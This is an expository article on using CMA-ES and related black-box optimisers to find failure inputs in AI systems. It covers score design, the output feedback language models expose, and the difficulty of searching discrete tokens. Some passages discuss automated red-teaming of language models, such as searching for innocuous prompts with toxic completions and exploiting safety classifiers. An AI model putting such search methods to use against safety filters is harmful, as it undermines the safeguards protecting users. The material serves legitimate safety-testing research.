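# CMA-ES as a search for failure inputs to black-box AI models, and its limits on discrete tokens

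## What does it mean to search a black-box model for failures?

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which dates from 1996, is an algorithm that searches for good inputs to a function using only the function's outputs. It draws a batch of candidates from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, ranks them by how well they did, reshapes the distribution towards the best ones, and draws again. People also use it to test AI systems, where a "good" input is one that makes the system fail, such as an image that a classifier mislabels or a traffic situation in which a self-driving car hits another vehicle.

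Pixel brightness and vehicle speed are continuous numbers, like the samples a Gaussian produces. A language model takes text, which is made of discrete tokens with no values in between. This difference matters a great deal, but the basic setting is the same for cars and for text.

### Testing from the outside

A tester can run a black-box model on chosen inputs but cannot see its weights (the learned numbers inside it) or its gradients (the derivatives that show how the output would change with each input number). *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the typical investigator in this position as an external regulator or an incident-response team that arrives after the fact. Developers can be in this position too. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, also count a system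 as a black box when its workings are visible but too complex to reason about, which covers most large neural networks.

A query is one run of the model on one input. Each query takes time and usually costs money, so the number of queries is the natural measure of the resources a search uses.

A failure is an output that breaks a stated requirement. If x is an input, f(x) is the system's output on x, and ψ is the set of outputs that meet the requirement, then x produces a failure when f(x) ∉ ψ. Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks that a tester might take on.

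Falsification is the search for any failure at all:

find x such that f(x) ∉ ψ.

One example is enough, however odd it is. Most-likely failure analysis adds a probability distribution p(x), which describes how often each input would turn up in use, and looks for the most probable input that still fails:

maximise p(x) subject to f(x) ∉ ψ.

A crash that requires a pedestrian to sprint at 40 km/h is a failure, but the engineers would rather hear about one in which the pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. They build p(x) from expert knowledge or fit it to data. Failure probability estimation, finally, is the attempt to measure how often failures happen:

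P_fail = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}], with x drawn from p(x).

The expression 1{…} equals 1 when the system fails and 0 otherwise, so its average E is the share of inputs that cause a failure. An optimiser such as CMA-ES works for falsification and, with a small change to what it optimises, for finding likely failures, but estimating the probability of failure requires other methods.

### Turning a requirement into a score

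Suppose two simulated drives end without a collision, but the nearest car stays at least 30 metres away in one and passes 60 centimetres away in the other. A pass/fail check gives both the same result, although the second drive is the better place to look for a crash. Testers therefore replace the check with a score c(x), computed from the system's output on input x, where lower means closer to failure. They choose the score and a threshold ε so that c(x) < ε exactly when the system has failed. They can then look for failures by searching for inputs that make c(x) small.

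The usual score for driving is the miss distance, which researchers at the Stanford AI Lab describe as the point of closest approach between two vehicles. The two drives above score 30 and 0.6. If the car must stay at least half a metre from everything, any drive that scores below 0.5 is a failure.

Requirements with several parts take more care to score. In an example from Corso and colleagues, two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. Each moment has two margins, the horizontal separation minus 500 and the vertical separation minus 100. The aircraft are safe as long as either margin is positive, so the larger one counts, and the score for the whole flight is the smallest value of this larger margin. This kind of score is called robustness. Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large magnitudes can dominate it. For example,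 when the aircraft are 2,000 feet apart horizontally and 50 feet apart vertically, the larger margin is 1,500, and the vertical separation, which is already too small, has no effect on it.

A tester who wants likely failures can include the probability in the score, for instance as c(x) − λp(x), where the positive number λ sets the weight of the probability.

Some systems return only pass or fail. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, tested a neural network that detects runways for an autonomous cargo aircraft. Each test specified an approach angle and a distance to the runway. A simulator turned these into an image, and the result showed only whether the network missed the runway. They point out that the cross-entropy method, which like CMA-ES narrows its sampling around the best candidates so far,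 relies on a real-valued output. They instead fitted a statistical model to the yes/no results to predict the probability of failure at points they had not yet tried. Even a real-valued score can be useless as a guide if it stays flat until the failure occurs.

### What a language model gives back

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. To write a reply, the model computes a number for every token in the vocabulary, converts these numbers into probabilities, picks the next token, and repeats. An outside tester may get several kinds of feedback from this process, some much more useful to a search than others.

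The poorest is a bare label: the model refused or it didn't, the content filter blocked the reply or let it through.

Log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities from which the model picked its tokens, carry much more information than the visible reply. If a change to the prompt raises the chance of a forbidden first word from 0.1% to 2%, the reply will probably stay the same, but the log-probability will show the increase. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) classes sampling probabilities as grey-box access, one step above black-box. The distinction is partly one of naming, since the weights and gradients stay hidden either way, but it also reflects how hard log-probabilities have become to get. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, tabulated what the big closed models return. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave the 20 most probable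 tokens at each position, GPT-5 gave none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 gave at most five, and only under some configurations. Google withdrew the feature with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude models never had it. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, requests for log-probabilities work only with the model's reasoning switched off, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned log-probabilities on request. These values are noisy, though. When the researchers repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks, the log-probability of a given token varied around its average. This noise alone can cause a search to misrank two candidates with nearly equal scores.

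When a model returns only text, the tester can still estimate a rough probability by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often an output appears. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) does this with up to 16 samples per piece of text, and notes that its purpose only requires estimates that rank the candidates roughly correctly. This is encouraging for CMA-ES, which also works from rankings, but each candidate then needs up to 16 queries instead of one.

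The remaining option is to have something else grade the reply, often a second language model acting as a judge. In the setup that Hsiao studied, the judge gives a True/False verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100. These scores are often coarser than the scale allows, because judges tend to choose from a few round numbers. Hsiao got a wider spread of scores by warning the judge that it had been overconfident and by having it argue both sides before deciding. Each judgement also requires another model run, which isn't included in a count of queries to the model under test.

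A classifier trained to judge replies is cheaper, and it gives the standard example of a graded score for text. *ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses Llama Guard 3, a safety filter that assigns each text a probability of being unsafe. Subtracting that probability from 1 gives a score that, like the miss distance, gets lower as a reply gets closer to failure. Three replies with unsafe probabilities of 0.02, 0.30 and 0.81 score 0.98, 0.70 and 0.19. With the threshold at 0.5, only the third is a failure, but the second gives the search more to build on than the first because it is closer to the threshold.

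A requirement can also cover the prompt. In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) looked for harmless-looking prompts with toxic completions. They maximised the sum of three terms, which rewarded a prompt that starts with a celebrity's name, a prompt that is not toxic, and a toxic output. Flipping the sign of this sum gives a score in the sense used here. A score can also measure something other than toxicity. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts that make a model ramble. Their score was a token limit minus the number of tokens in the reply, so a score of zero or less meant the reply had reached the limit.

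Unlike a reply's length, which can be measured directly, toxicity is estimated by a classifier. A search that optimizes hard for the classifier's score will find texts that the classifier misjudges as readily as texts that are really toxic, so a person has to read the results.

### The random-sampling baseline

The simplest way to search for failures is to draw inputs at random from p(x), run the model on each, and stop at the first failure. This method needs no score, and it is the baseline that any more sophisticated method has to beat.

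Write p, without the x, for the failure probability P_fail. If the draws are independent, the chance that N queries all pass is (1 − p)^N. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs this to be no more than 0.05, which gives

N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The 3 comes from ln(20), which is almost exactly 3, and the approximation holds because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. A failure that occurs once in 100 inputs takes 299 queries. At 1 in 10,000 it takes about 30,000, and at one in a million about three million. Conversely, a tester who has run 30,000 random queries without a failure can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000. Corso and colleagues quote a more general bound for this purpose, Hoeffding's inequality, but it is extremely loose for rare failures and would require roughly 184 million queries without a failure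 to support the same statement.

Running 30,000 queries takes little time on a small image classifier, but would take about three weeks on a driving simulator that needs a minute per run. Failures at this rate are worth finding because a model that handles a million requests a day would fail about a hundred times daily. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes more generally that large-scale use can make low-probability events eventually certain.

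Chance can also affect the model's output, because language models usually pick their tokens at random according to the computed probabilities. The same prompt may therefore pass on one run and fail on the next. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) holds the prompt fixed and studies only this kind of randomness. The difficulty is the same, since seeing even one rare failure takes an impractical number of runs. Eshra and colleagues removed this randomness by having the model always take its most probable token, which leaves the choice of prompt as the only source of chance.

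For text, the harder problem is choosing p(x). Traffic engineers can measure how fast pedestrians walk, but there is no agreed distribution over everything people might type. Hardy and colleagues used the probability that the model under test assigns to the prompt. They found that an attacker trained for toxicity alone drifted towards improbable text, so the choice of p(x) affects which failures turn up. Eshra and colleagues constructed an artificial distribution that others can reproduce, and they caution against reading the resulting probabilities as rates in real use. A failure rate such as one in 10,000 means little unless the distribution of inputs is specified.

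### How many texts there are

A tester cannot try every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, even a short prompt of 20 tokens could be any of 50,000^20, or about 10^94, different texts. A billion queries would cover roughly one part in 10^85 of them.

Although the space of possible driving scenarios is infinite, a tester can still search it by starting from a near miss, making the other car slightly faster, and checking whether the gap shrinks. Tokens can't be adjusted this way because the numbers that identify them are only positions in a list. Tokens 4,217 and 4,218 need not be related, and there is nothing between them. Jones and colleagues say the problem is hard partly because of this discreteness and partly because very few prompts produce the behaviour being sought.

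A model represents each token internally as an embedding, a vector of often hundreds or thousands of continuous numbers. Vectors have distances and directions between them, and they can be sampled from a Gaussian. But a tester with black-box access can't see the embeddings or feed vectors into the model. The interface takes text, so every vector has to be converted to a token before it can be part of a query.

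CMA-ES has a record of finding failures where inputs are continuous. It is unclear whether it can still do so when the input is a sequence of tokens and, if not, which parts of the algorithm a tester has to replace. Even if the search finds a failure, the tester still has to work out what it shows about how often the model fails.

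## How does CMA-ES work, step by step?

CMA-ES searches with a single Gaussian distribution, which it updates after every generation. The distribution is centred on the mean m, a point in the search space. The step size σ sets its overall width, and the covariance matrix C, an n-by-n table of numbers, sets its shape and direction. When C is the identity matrix I (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), the samples form a round cloud. Other values of C can stretch the cloud into an ellipse, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, at any angle.

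Hans-Paul Schwefel and Ingo Rechenberg developed the first evolution strategies in the 1960s and early 1970s. They made random changes to a candidate and kept the result if it scored better. Rechenberg also gave a rule for the size of the changes, which increases if more than one in five helps and decreases if fewer do. That rule adjusts the width of the cloud but not its shape. Nikolaus Hansen and Andreas Ostermeier introduced the covariance matrix, which adjusts the shape, in 1996 and published a fuller version of the algorithm in 2001. The formulas below come from today's standard description, Hansen's tutorial *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (2016).

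### One generation

The algorithm begins by drawing λ candidates:

x_k = m + σ y_k, with y_k drawn from N(0, C), for k = 1, …, λ.

Here N(0, C) is the Gaussian with centre zero and covariance matrix C, and y_k is the step from the mean to the candidate before σ scales it. The tester runs the model on all λ candidates, which takes λ queries, and sorts them from lowest score (closest to failure) to highest. The updates that follow use only this order, so scores of 0.19, 0.70 and 0.98 have the same effect as scores of 1, 3 and 5,000.

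Next the mean moves. Write y_1 for the step that led to the best candidate, y_2 for the second best, and so on. The algorithm keeps the best μ steps, normally half of them, and averages them with weights w_1 ≥ w_2 ≥ … that add up to 1:

⟨y⟩ = w_1 y_1 + … + w_μ y_μ

m ← m + σ⟨y⟩.

CMA-ES averages the top candidates instead of moving straight to the best one because a single candidate may rank first by luck, and averaging removes some of that luck. The quantity μ_eff = 1/(w_1² + … + w_μ²) measures the amount of averaging. It equals μ when the weights are equal and 1 when the best candidate gets all the weight.

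### The step size and its path

The algorithm adjusts σ by looking at several generations together. If the mean keeps moving in the same direction, fewer and longer steps would cover the same ground, so σ should grow. If successive moves cancel out, the search is jumping back and forth over its target and σ should shrink. To tell these cases apart, the algorithm keeps a fading sum of recent moves, called an evolution path:

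p_σ ← (1 − c_σ) p_σ + √(c_σ(2 − c_σ)μ_eff) · C^(−1/2)⟨y⟩.

The learning rate c_σ sets how fast old moves fade. (A letter c with a subscript is always a learning rate here, while c(x) is still the score.) The factor C^(−1/2) undoes the stretching by C, so that a move along the long axis of the cloud doesn't count as longer just because the cloud is long there. The square root keeps the path at a standard length. If the ranking were pure chance, p_σ would behave like a draw from N(0, I), whose average length E‖N(0, I)‖ is roughly √n. The algorithm compares the two lengths:

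σ ← σ · exp[(c_σ/d_σ)(‖p_σ‖/E‖N(0, I)‖ − 1)].

A path longer than chance would produce makes σ bigger, a shorter one makes it smaller, and the damping d_σ limits the change.

Doubling every entry of C also widens the cloud, so C could in principle control the width. Hansen argues that C adapts too slowly to do this. On a round bowl, a competitive search has to shrink its steps by a factor of about 1.28 every n queries, and C cannot safely change that fast when n is large.

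### The covariance matrix

The update of C makes successful steps more likely to come up again. It mixes the old matrix with two new terms:

C ← (1 − c_1 − c_μ) C + c_1 p_c p_cᵀ + c_μ (w_1 y_1 y_1ᵀ + … + w_μ y_μ y_μᵀ).

For any vector y, adding y yᵀ to C increases the spread along the line through y but not at right angles to it. The last term, the rank-μ update, does this for each of the kept steps. A small generation holds far too little information to estimate a whole matrix. Even on a round bowl, a reliable estimate from one generation needs μ_eff of around 10n, by Hansen's figures. The algorithm therefore changes C only a little at a time, which keeps information from earlier generations in the matrix.

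The middle term is the rank-one update, and it uses a second evolution path:

p_c ← (1 − c_c) p_c + √(c_c(2 − c_c)μ_eff) · ⟨y⟩.

The path p_c keeps the sign of each step, which the rank-μ term loses because y yᵀ is the same matrix for y and −y. The rank-μ term is therefore the same for ten steps east as for five steps east and five west. In the path, ten steps east add up, while five east and five west cancel, so a direction of steady progress gets extra spread. With the path, CMA-ES can learn a single long axis in a number of queries that grows only in proportion to n, even though c_1 is only about 2/n². The update of p_c pauses whenever p_σ is unusually long, typically because the starting σ was far too small. The pause keeps C from stretching too quickly.

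Since 2016, Hansen's default has also used the rejected candidates, giving them negative weights in the rank-μ term. This "active update" reduces spread along directions that led to bad scores.

### Default settings

Hansen gives a formula for every constant, so the user has little to tune.

| Setting | Default | n = 2 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates per generation, λ | 4 + ⌊3 ln n⌋ | 6 | 17 |
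| Candidates kept, μ | ⌊λ/2⌋ | 3 | 8 |
| Weights w_i | ln((λ+1)/2) − ln i, scaled to sum to 1 | 0.637, 0.285, 0.078 | 0.315 down to 0.017 |
| μ_eff | 1/Σw_i² | 2.03 | 5.10 |
| c_σ | (μ_eff + 2)/(n + μ_eff + 5) | 0.446 | 0.064 |
| d_σ | 1 + 2 max(0, √((μ_eff − 1)/(n + 1)) − 1) + c_σ | 1.446 | 1.064 |
| c_c | (4 + μ_eff/n)/(n + 4 + 2μ_eff/n) | 0.625 | 0.039 |
| c_1 | 2/((n + 1.3)² + μ_eff) | 0.155 | 0.00019 |
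| c_μ | min(1 − c_1, 2(μ_eff − 2 + 1/μ_eff)/((n + 2)² + μ_eff)) | 0.058 | 0.00063 |

The last two rows fall so steeply because C contains n(n + 1)/2 separate numbers: 3 in two dimensions and 5,050 in a hundred.

The user has to choose the starting m and σ. C starts as the identity matrix I, and both paths start at zero. Hansen's rule of thumb is that the best point should lie within about 3σ of the starting mean in every coordinate. If every input ranges from a to b, σ = 0.3(b − a) is adequate. Inputs on very different scales, such as a speed in metres per second and a distance in millimetres, need rescaling first.

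A Gaussian is unbounded, so some candidates will fall outside the allowed range, such as those with a negative pixel brightness. One remedy is to run the model on the nearest allowed point and add a penalty that grows with the candidate's distance from that point. Hansen otherwise advises keeping the default settings, except to raise λ or, on noisy problems, to update C more slowly.

### A generation by hand

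Take the score c(x) = x1² + 100 x2², a bowl that is a hundred times more sensitive to x2 than to x1. It looks like a narrow valley along the x1 axis, with its lowest point at (0, 0). Start on the valley floor at m = (5, 0), where the score is 25, with σ = 1 and C = I. Suppose the six samples come out like this:

| Rank | Step y | Candidate x | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1.5, 0.1) | (3.5, 0.1) | 13.25 | 0.637 |
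| 2 | (−0.5, 0.2) | (4.5, 0.2) | 24.25 | 0.285 |
| 3 | (0.9, −0.1) | (5.9, −0.1) | 35.81 | 0.078 |
| 4 | (0.3, −0.8) | (5.3, −0.8) | 92.09 | none |
| 5 | (−0.8, 1.1) | (4.2, 1.1) | 138.64 | none |
| 6 | (0.7, −1.4) | (5.7, −1.4) | 228.49 | none |

Although the third candidate moved the wrong way along the valley, it ranked above the fifth, which moved the right way but also up the valley wall. At this stage, the ranking depends mostly on x2.

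The weighted average of the three kept steps is ⟨y⟩ = (−1.027, 0.113), so the mean moves to (3.973, 0.113), where the score is 17.05.

For the step size, the factor √(c_σ(2 − c_σ)μ_eff) is 1.186, and the path is p_σ = (−1.218, 0.134), with length 1.226. Under random selection, the average length in two dimensions would be 1.253. The path is slightly shorter than that, so σ drops from 1 to 0.993.

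For the covariance matrix, the corresponding square root is 1.320, which gives p_c = (−1.356, 0.149). The old matrix keeps a share of 1 − 0.155 − 0.058 = 0.787. The spread (variance) along each axis is then:

along x1: 0.787 + 0.155 × 1.839 + 0.058 × 1.568 = 1.163

along x2: 0.787 + 0.155 × 0.022 + 0.058 × 0.019 = 0.792.

In each line, 0.155 multiplies the squared entry of p_c, and 0.058 multiplies the weighted average of the squared entries of the kept steps. The off-diagonal entry of C is −0.039, a slight tilt caused by random sampling. The round cloud has begun to lengthen along the valley, and the ratio between the two variances is now 1.47. The active update speeds up this lengthening because all three rejected candidates were on the valley walls. With the default negative weights, the variances are 1.229 and 0.726, a ratio of 1.69.

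The ideal ratio for this bowl is 100. If every generation multiplied the ratio by 1.47, reaching 100 would take twelve generations, or 72 queries, though a real run is less regular.

If the search had started at (5, 3), high on the wall, the best steps would have pointed down the wall, and C would at first have lengthened across the valley, which is the right response on a slope. C lengthens this way because the rank-μ term measures steps from the old mean. The cross-entropy method instead measures the spread of the kept candidates around their own average, which on a slope shrinks the cloud in the direction it should move. Hansen demonstrates the difference on a tilted plane, keeping 50 of 150 samples.

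### What C has to do with curvature

The ratio of 100 comes from the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply a function curves in each direction. For this bowl, H has 2 and 200 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its inverse has 0.5 and 0.005 on the diagonal. A Gaussian whose covariance matrix is proportional to H⁻¹ is √100 = 10 times as wide along x1 as along x2, as are the bowl's contour lines.

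Sampling from that Gaussian is equivalent to measuring x2 in units a tenth the size and then searching a round bowl with a round cloud. The same holds for any quadratic bowl, however stretched or tilted. Hansen therefore takes H⁻¹ to be the best possible C, up to a constant factor, which doesn't matter because σ sets the overall width.

C offers more than a downhill direction. At the new mean (3.973, 0.113) the gradient is (7.9, 22.6), so the steepest way down points mostly across the valley, about 70 degrees away from the minimum. Multiplying the gradient by H⁻¹ corrects the direction exactly. Quasi-Newton methods, a standard family of optimisers, estimate H⁻¹ from gradients, while CMA-ES builds a similar matrix, C, from rankings alone.

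When Hansen wrote the tutorial, good intuition and strong experimental evidence supported the claim that C approaches H⁻¹, up to a scalar factor, but there was no rigorous proof. Several papers prove parts of this claim. Akimoto (2012) proved that C becomes proportional to the inverse Hessian for a variant derived from natural-gradient theory, on quadratic bowls and any order-preserving transformation of them. Shir and Yehudayoff, in *On the covariance-Hessian relation in evolution strategies*, proved that when samples come from a round cloud that never changes shape, the covariance of the winning samples tends to a multiple of H⁻¹ as the population grows. The rankings therefore contain this information even before C is adapted. *Convergence Analysis of the Hessian Estimation Evolution Strategy* (2020) proves that C converges to a multiple of H⁻¹ for a relative of CMA-ES with a different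 update rule.

The standard algorithm is harder to analyse because m, σ, C and both paths all influence one another. *Irreducibility of nonsmooth state-space models with an application to CMA-ES* (2024) shows that a steady long-run rate would follow if the combined state, suitably rescaled, settled into stable random behaviour. *Linear convergence of evolution strategies to local minima* (Gissler, 2026) credits Gissler's 2024 thesis with proving that CMA-ES converges linearly on functions with ellipsoidal contours. Linear convergence means that the distance to the minimum shrinks, on average, by a constant factor per generation.

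The scores testers work with have many local minima. Gissler's own theorem covers such functions, but for a simpler strategy that adapts σ and not C. If that strategy starts close enough to a smooth local minimum with a small enough step size, it converges to that minimum with high probability, even if a better one exists elsewhere. Gissler illustrates this on the ten-dimensional Rastrigin function, a bowl covered in regular dents. Runs that started 0.05 from the bottom of a dent with σ = 0.01 converged to it.

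### Stopping and restarting

Once a run settles into a local optimum that contains no failures, continuing it is wasted effort. The usual remedy is to detect this and restart the search.

Implementations stop a run when scores no longer change, the cloud has shrunk to almost nothing, or C is so stretched that the arithmetic becomes unreliable. Tanabe (2026), in *Quantitative Performance Analysis of Stopping Criteria for CMA-ES*, compared 11 such rules from pycma, the Python library that Hansen maintains, on 24 standard test functions in 2 to 40 dimensions. The rule for flat scores was most often the first to trigger. By default, it ends a run as soon as the best score in a generation equals the score three quarters of the way down the ranking. With six candidates, that means a four-way tie for best. A language model judge that grades in round numbers could easily produce such a tie in the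 first generation, so this setting is worth checking when scores are coarse.

Other rules can stop the search too early or too late. In one of Tanabe's ten-dimensional runs, a rule based on small score differences would have stopped the search after 3,580 queries, although the best score improved until query 4,536. A rule based on long-term stagnation would not have stopped it until query 7,000. Tanabe found that stopping when any of the rules fires was among the most accurate policies in most cases.

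After a run stops, IPOP (increasing population) restarts the search with λ doubled. A larger population averages over more of the landscape and is less likely to get stuck in the nearest local minimum, but each generation uses more queries. BIPOP (bi-population) switches between these growing runs and short runs with small populations and randomly reduced step sizes. It always picks the kind that has used fewer queries so far. *The Modular CMA-ES* (de Nobel, Vermetten and colleagues, 2026) reports that BIPOP is among the best performers on the standard test functions. The paper also includes a repelling restart, which keeps a list of the local minima that earlier runs explored and pushes new candidates away from them. That could suit a tester who already has one failure and wants a different one.

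### Today's variants

*The Modular CMA-ES* describes a software framework that splits the algorithm into fourteen interchangeable parts, such as the sampler, the step-size rule, the matrix update and the restart strategy. Combining the options for each part gives 14,859,936 versions of the algorithm.

In one experiment, de Nobel and colleagues changed only the matrix update and ran each version 100 times per function and dimension. Two updates that maintain a factor of C instead of C itself took much less computing time, with no significant loss of performance on most functions. A version that learns only the diagonal of C did very well on a stretched bowl aligned with the axes, like the one above, but badly on the same bowl rotated, because a diagonal matrix can only stretch the search along the axes. On functions with many dips, the choice of update made little difference.

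The researchers then let an automatic tuner choose a version for each of the 24 functions in five dimensions. The default, which ran without restarts, failed to reach the target reliably on about half of the functions. The tuned versions needed at most half as many queries as the default, and often far fewer. On 12 of the 24 functions, they matched or beat the best algorithm from a 2009 comparison. But the tuner used 50,000 trial runs per function, which is impractical when each query takes a minute of driving simulation. The runs also had to come within 10⁻⁸ of the optimal score, whereas a tester looking for any failure can stop once the score drops below the failure threshold.

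In an analysis of the tuning data, of Hansen's choices, the path-length rule for σ generally helped, while the active update hurt performance slightly on average. That average covers every combination the tuner tried, and the effect of one part depends on the others, so it is weak evidence of how the active update affects an otherwise standard CMA-ES.

### How its relatives use the scores

Other derivative-free methods for continuous inputs differ from CMA-ES mostly in how much they extract from each score.

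The (1+1)-ES, the oldest and simplest evolution strategy, makes one new candidate per generation, which replaces the current one if it is better. The share of successful candidates sets the step size, as in Rechenberg's rule, but the basic version doesn't record which directions worked. De Nobel and colleagues include a (1+1)-CMA-ES, which adds a covariance matrix and updates it only after a success.

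Natural evolution strategies are much closer to CMA-ES. Like CMA-ES, they sample from a Gaussian, and the common versions use ranks, but they derive all updates from a single principle, a gradient step on the distribution's parameters. De Nobel and colleagues describe the best-known version, xNES, as a principled alternative to CMA-ES without the evolution paths. In their comparison, the xNES matrix update tended to need more queries than the standard one, although it often needed the fewest on four functions. They ran xNES with a step-size rule made for CMA-ES, which may have hurt its performance.

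A finite-difference method estimates the gradient by changing one input number by a small amount h, dividing the change in score by h, and repeating this for every input. It needs the sizes of the score differences, while CMA-ES needs only the ranking of the scores. Dividing by a small h also amplifies any noise in the scores, which can hide the real change. One gradient in 100 dimensions takes 101 queries, about as many as six generations of CMA-ES, and it contains no information about curvature.

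Differential evolution keeps a population of candidates and no explicit distribution. To make a new candidate, it takes one member of the population, adds a scaled difference between two others, and mixes the result with the member it may replace. It keeps the better of the two, so each score decides only one comparison. The shape of the landscape still influences the search, because when the population lies along a valley, the differences between its members do too.

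Bayesian optimisation tries to learn as much as possible from each query. It fits a statistical model to all the inputs and scores so far, then uses the model's predictions and uncertainty to choose the next input. The runway tests by Moss and colleagues took a similar approach, with a model fitted to yes/no results. Bayesian optimisation is often a better choice than CMA-ES when there are few input variables and only a few hundred queries are possible, since CMA-ES may need that many just to learn C. It becomes less attractive as the number of variables grows, because the model has to cover too large a space, and as the number of queries grows, because the computing time for the usual kind of model increases with the cube of that number.

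## What does CMA-ES require of the search space?

CMA-ES hardly requires a smooth search space, and how low the dimension must be depends largely on how many queries the tester can make. The requirement that the space be continuous combines several separate needs, some of which a discrete space might partly meet. Text is not continuous, smooth or low-dimensional, as CMA-ES is often said to require, but this alone does not rule out using CMA-ES on it.

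### Smoothness

CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the sampled points, so the score's behavior between them does not affect the search. Hansen recommends it for problems where quasi-Newton methods fail because the landscape is rugged, with sharp bends, discontinuities, outliers, noise or local optima.

The Rastrigin function, a bowl covered in dents, shows why sampling helps. Along one coordinate it is x² − 10 cos(2πx) plus a constant. At x = 3 the bowl has a slope of 6, while the dents around that point add slopes of up to 63 in either direction, so following the gradient mostly leads into the nearest dent. A cloud of samples with σ = 2 covers several dents. The dents can change the score by at most 20 per coordinate, so the farther apart two candidates are, the more their ranking depends on the bowl.

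But when Nomura, Akimoto and Ono (2024) ran default CMA-ES on five such functions, each a bowl with ripples, in *CMA-ES with Learning Rate Adaptation*, it often failed to reach the lowest point. A version that learned more slowly did much better. They also warn that slower learning may do harm on functions with many dips and no clear overall shape, and suggest restarts for those. CMA-ES can therefore cope with a rugged landscape as long as there is a trend at the scale of the cloud.

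### Invariances

CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the scores, so it is invariant to replacing c(x) with any strictly increasing function of it, such as its cube or its logarithm. Adding 100 to every score above 0.5 creates a sudden jump around every low-scoring region, but it preserves the order, so a run with the same random draws would visit exactly the same points. A tester therefore doesn't need to calibrate a judge. Confidence from 0 to 100 and probability from 0 to 1 work equally well if they put the replies in the same order. Rounding the scores to the nearest ten can change the search because it creates ties.

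The search also runs the same way if the tester shifts, rotates or rescales the input space, or applies any other invertible linear transformation, provided the tester adjusts the starting mean and covariance matrix to match. Hansen values these invariances because a result on one function then holds for a whole class of functions.

In practice C starts as the identity matrix whatever the units are, so poorly chosen units mean extra queries while C adapts. *Convergence analysis of CMA-ES* (Gissler, 2024) plots runs on bowl-shaped functions stretched by different amounts. On a round bowl, the score fell to around 10⁻¹⁴ in about 250 generations. When the curvature in the steepest direction was a million times that in the gentlest, reaching the same score took about 600.

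The same is not true of nonlinear changes of coordinates. For example, renumbering a vocabulary changes the landscape for a search over token numbers, even though the texts and their scores stay the same.

### Averages of good candidates

The new mean is a weighted average of the best candidates, so it lies in their convex hull, the region that a rubber band stretched around them would enclose (Toure, Auger and Hansen, 2021, *Global linear convergence of Evolution Strategies with recombination on scaling-invariant functions*). In a driving test, if pedestrians walking at 1.2 and 1.6 metres per second both cause near misses, one walking at 1.4 probably does too, so 1.4 is a good speed to try next. If the average of two good candidates were no better than a random point, moving the mean there would achieve nothing.

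The average doesn't have to be good every time. Take the score

c(x) = x1² + x2² + 20 x1²x2² / (x1² + x2²), with c(0, 0) = 0.

The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both score 1, but the point halfway between them scores 3. The search can still make progress, because moving towards (0, 0) from anywhere lowers the score. Two separate failure regions are harder to handle, since the mean may land between them, where inputs don't cause failures. Usually one region happens to supply more of the top candidates, and the search settles there and misses the other.

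Averaging also requires every vector drawn from the Gaussian to be a usable input. When some are not, a tester might move each one to the nearest allowed point and update the distribution from the moved points. Hansen advises against this because the updates rely on the candidates following the distribution they were drawn from. Using moved points can make σ grow without limit or shrink too fast. A penalty solves the problem when a few pixels are out of range, but with text, the tester would have to move every sampled vector.

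### Scores that differ

A ranking contains information only if the candidates' scores differ. When all the scores tie, the order is arbitrary and independent of the samples, which *Irreducibility of nonsmooth state-space models with an application to CMA-ES* calls neutral selection. Unless a stopping rule ends the run, CMA-ES then keeps taking random steps, with no preferred direction for the mean and no trend in the logarithm of σ.

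With the default settings in 100 dimensions, each such generation moves the mean by about 4.4σ (10σ/√μ_eff). The moves partly cancel, so after 100 generations, or 1,700 queries, the mean is typically about 44σ from where it started if σ stays constant. This drift is in a random direction, which in 100 dimensions is unlikely to lead anywhere useful.

Increasing σ can break ties by placing some candidates beyond the plateau. When the score is flat, Hansen prefers to stop the search and redesign the score. With text, rounding sampled numbers to tokens also creates plateaus, even when the score itself is finely graded.

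### What the proofs cover

Most convergence proofs concern scaling-invariant functions. A function is scaling-invariant around its optimum x* if, for all vectors x and y and every positive number ρ,

c(x* + x) ≤ c(x* + y) exactly when c(x* + ρx) ≤ c(x* + ρy).

In other words, moving two points closer to the optimum by the same factor never changes which of them is better. Every quadratic bowl has this property, as does the earlier score with the bad halfway point.

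Toure and colleagues studied strategies that adapt σ but not C, on continuously differentiable functions of this class and any strictly increasing transformation of them. The transformation can introduce jumps, so the analysis also covers discontinuous scores. They proved that the logarithm of the distance to the optimum, divided by the number of generations, approaches a constant. The strategy converges linearly if this constant is negative and diverges if it is positive, but they had to determine the sign by simulation.

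*Global Linear Convergence of Evolution Strategies* (2022) proves convergence for a broader class of functions, including strongly convex ones whose gradients don't change too abruptly. The proof allows C to adapt, but only if the ratio between the cloud's longest and shortest axes stays below a fixed limit. Toure and colleagues note that CMA-ES itself imposes no such limit.

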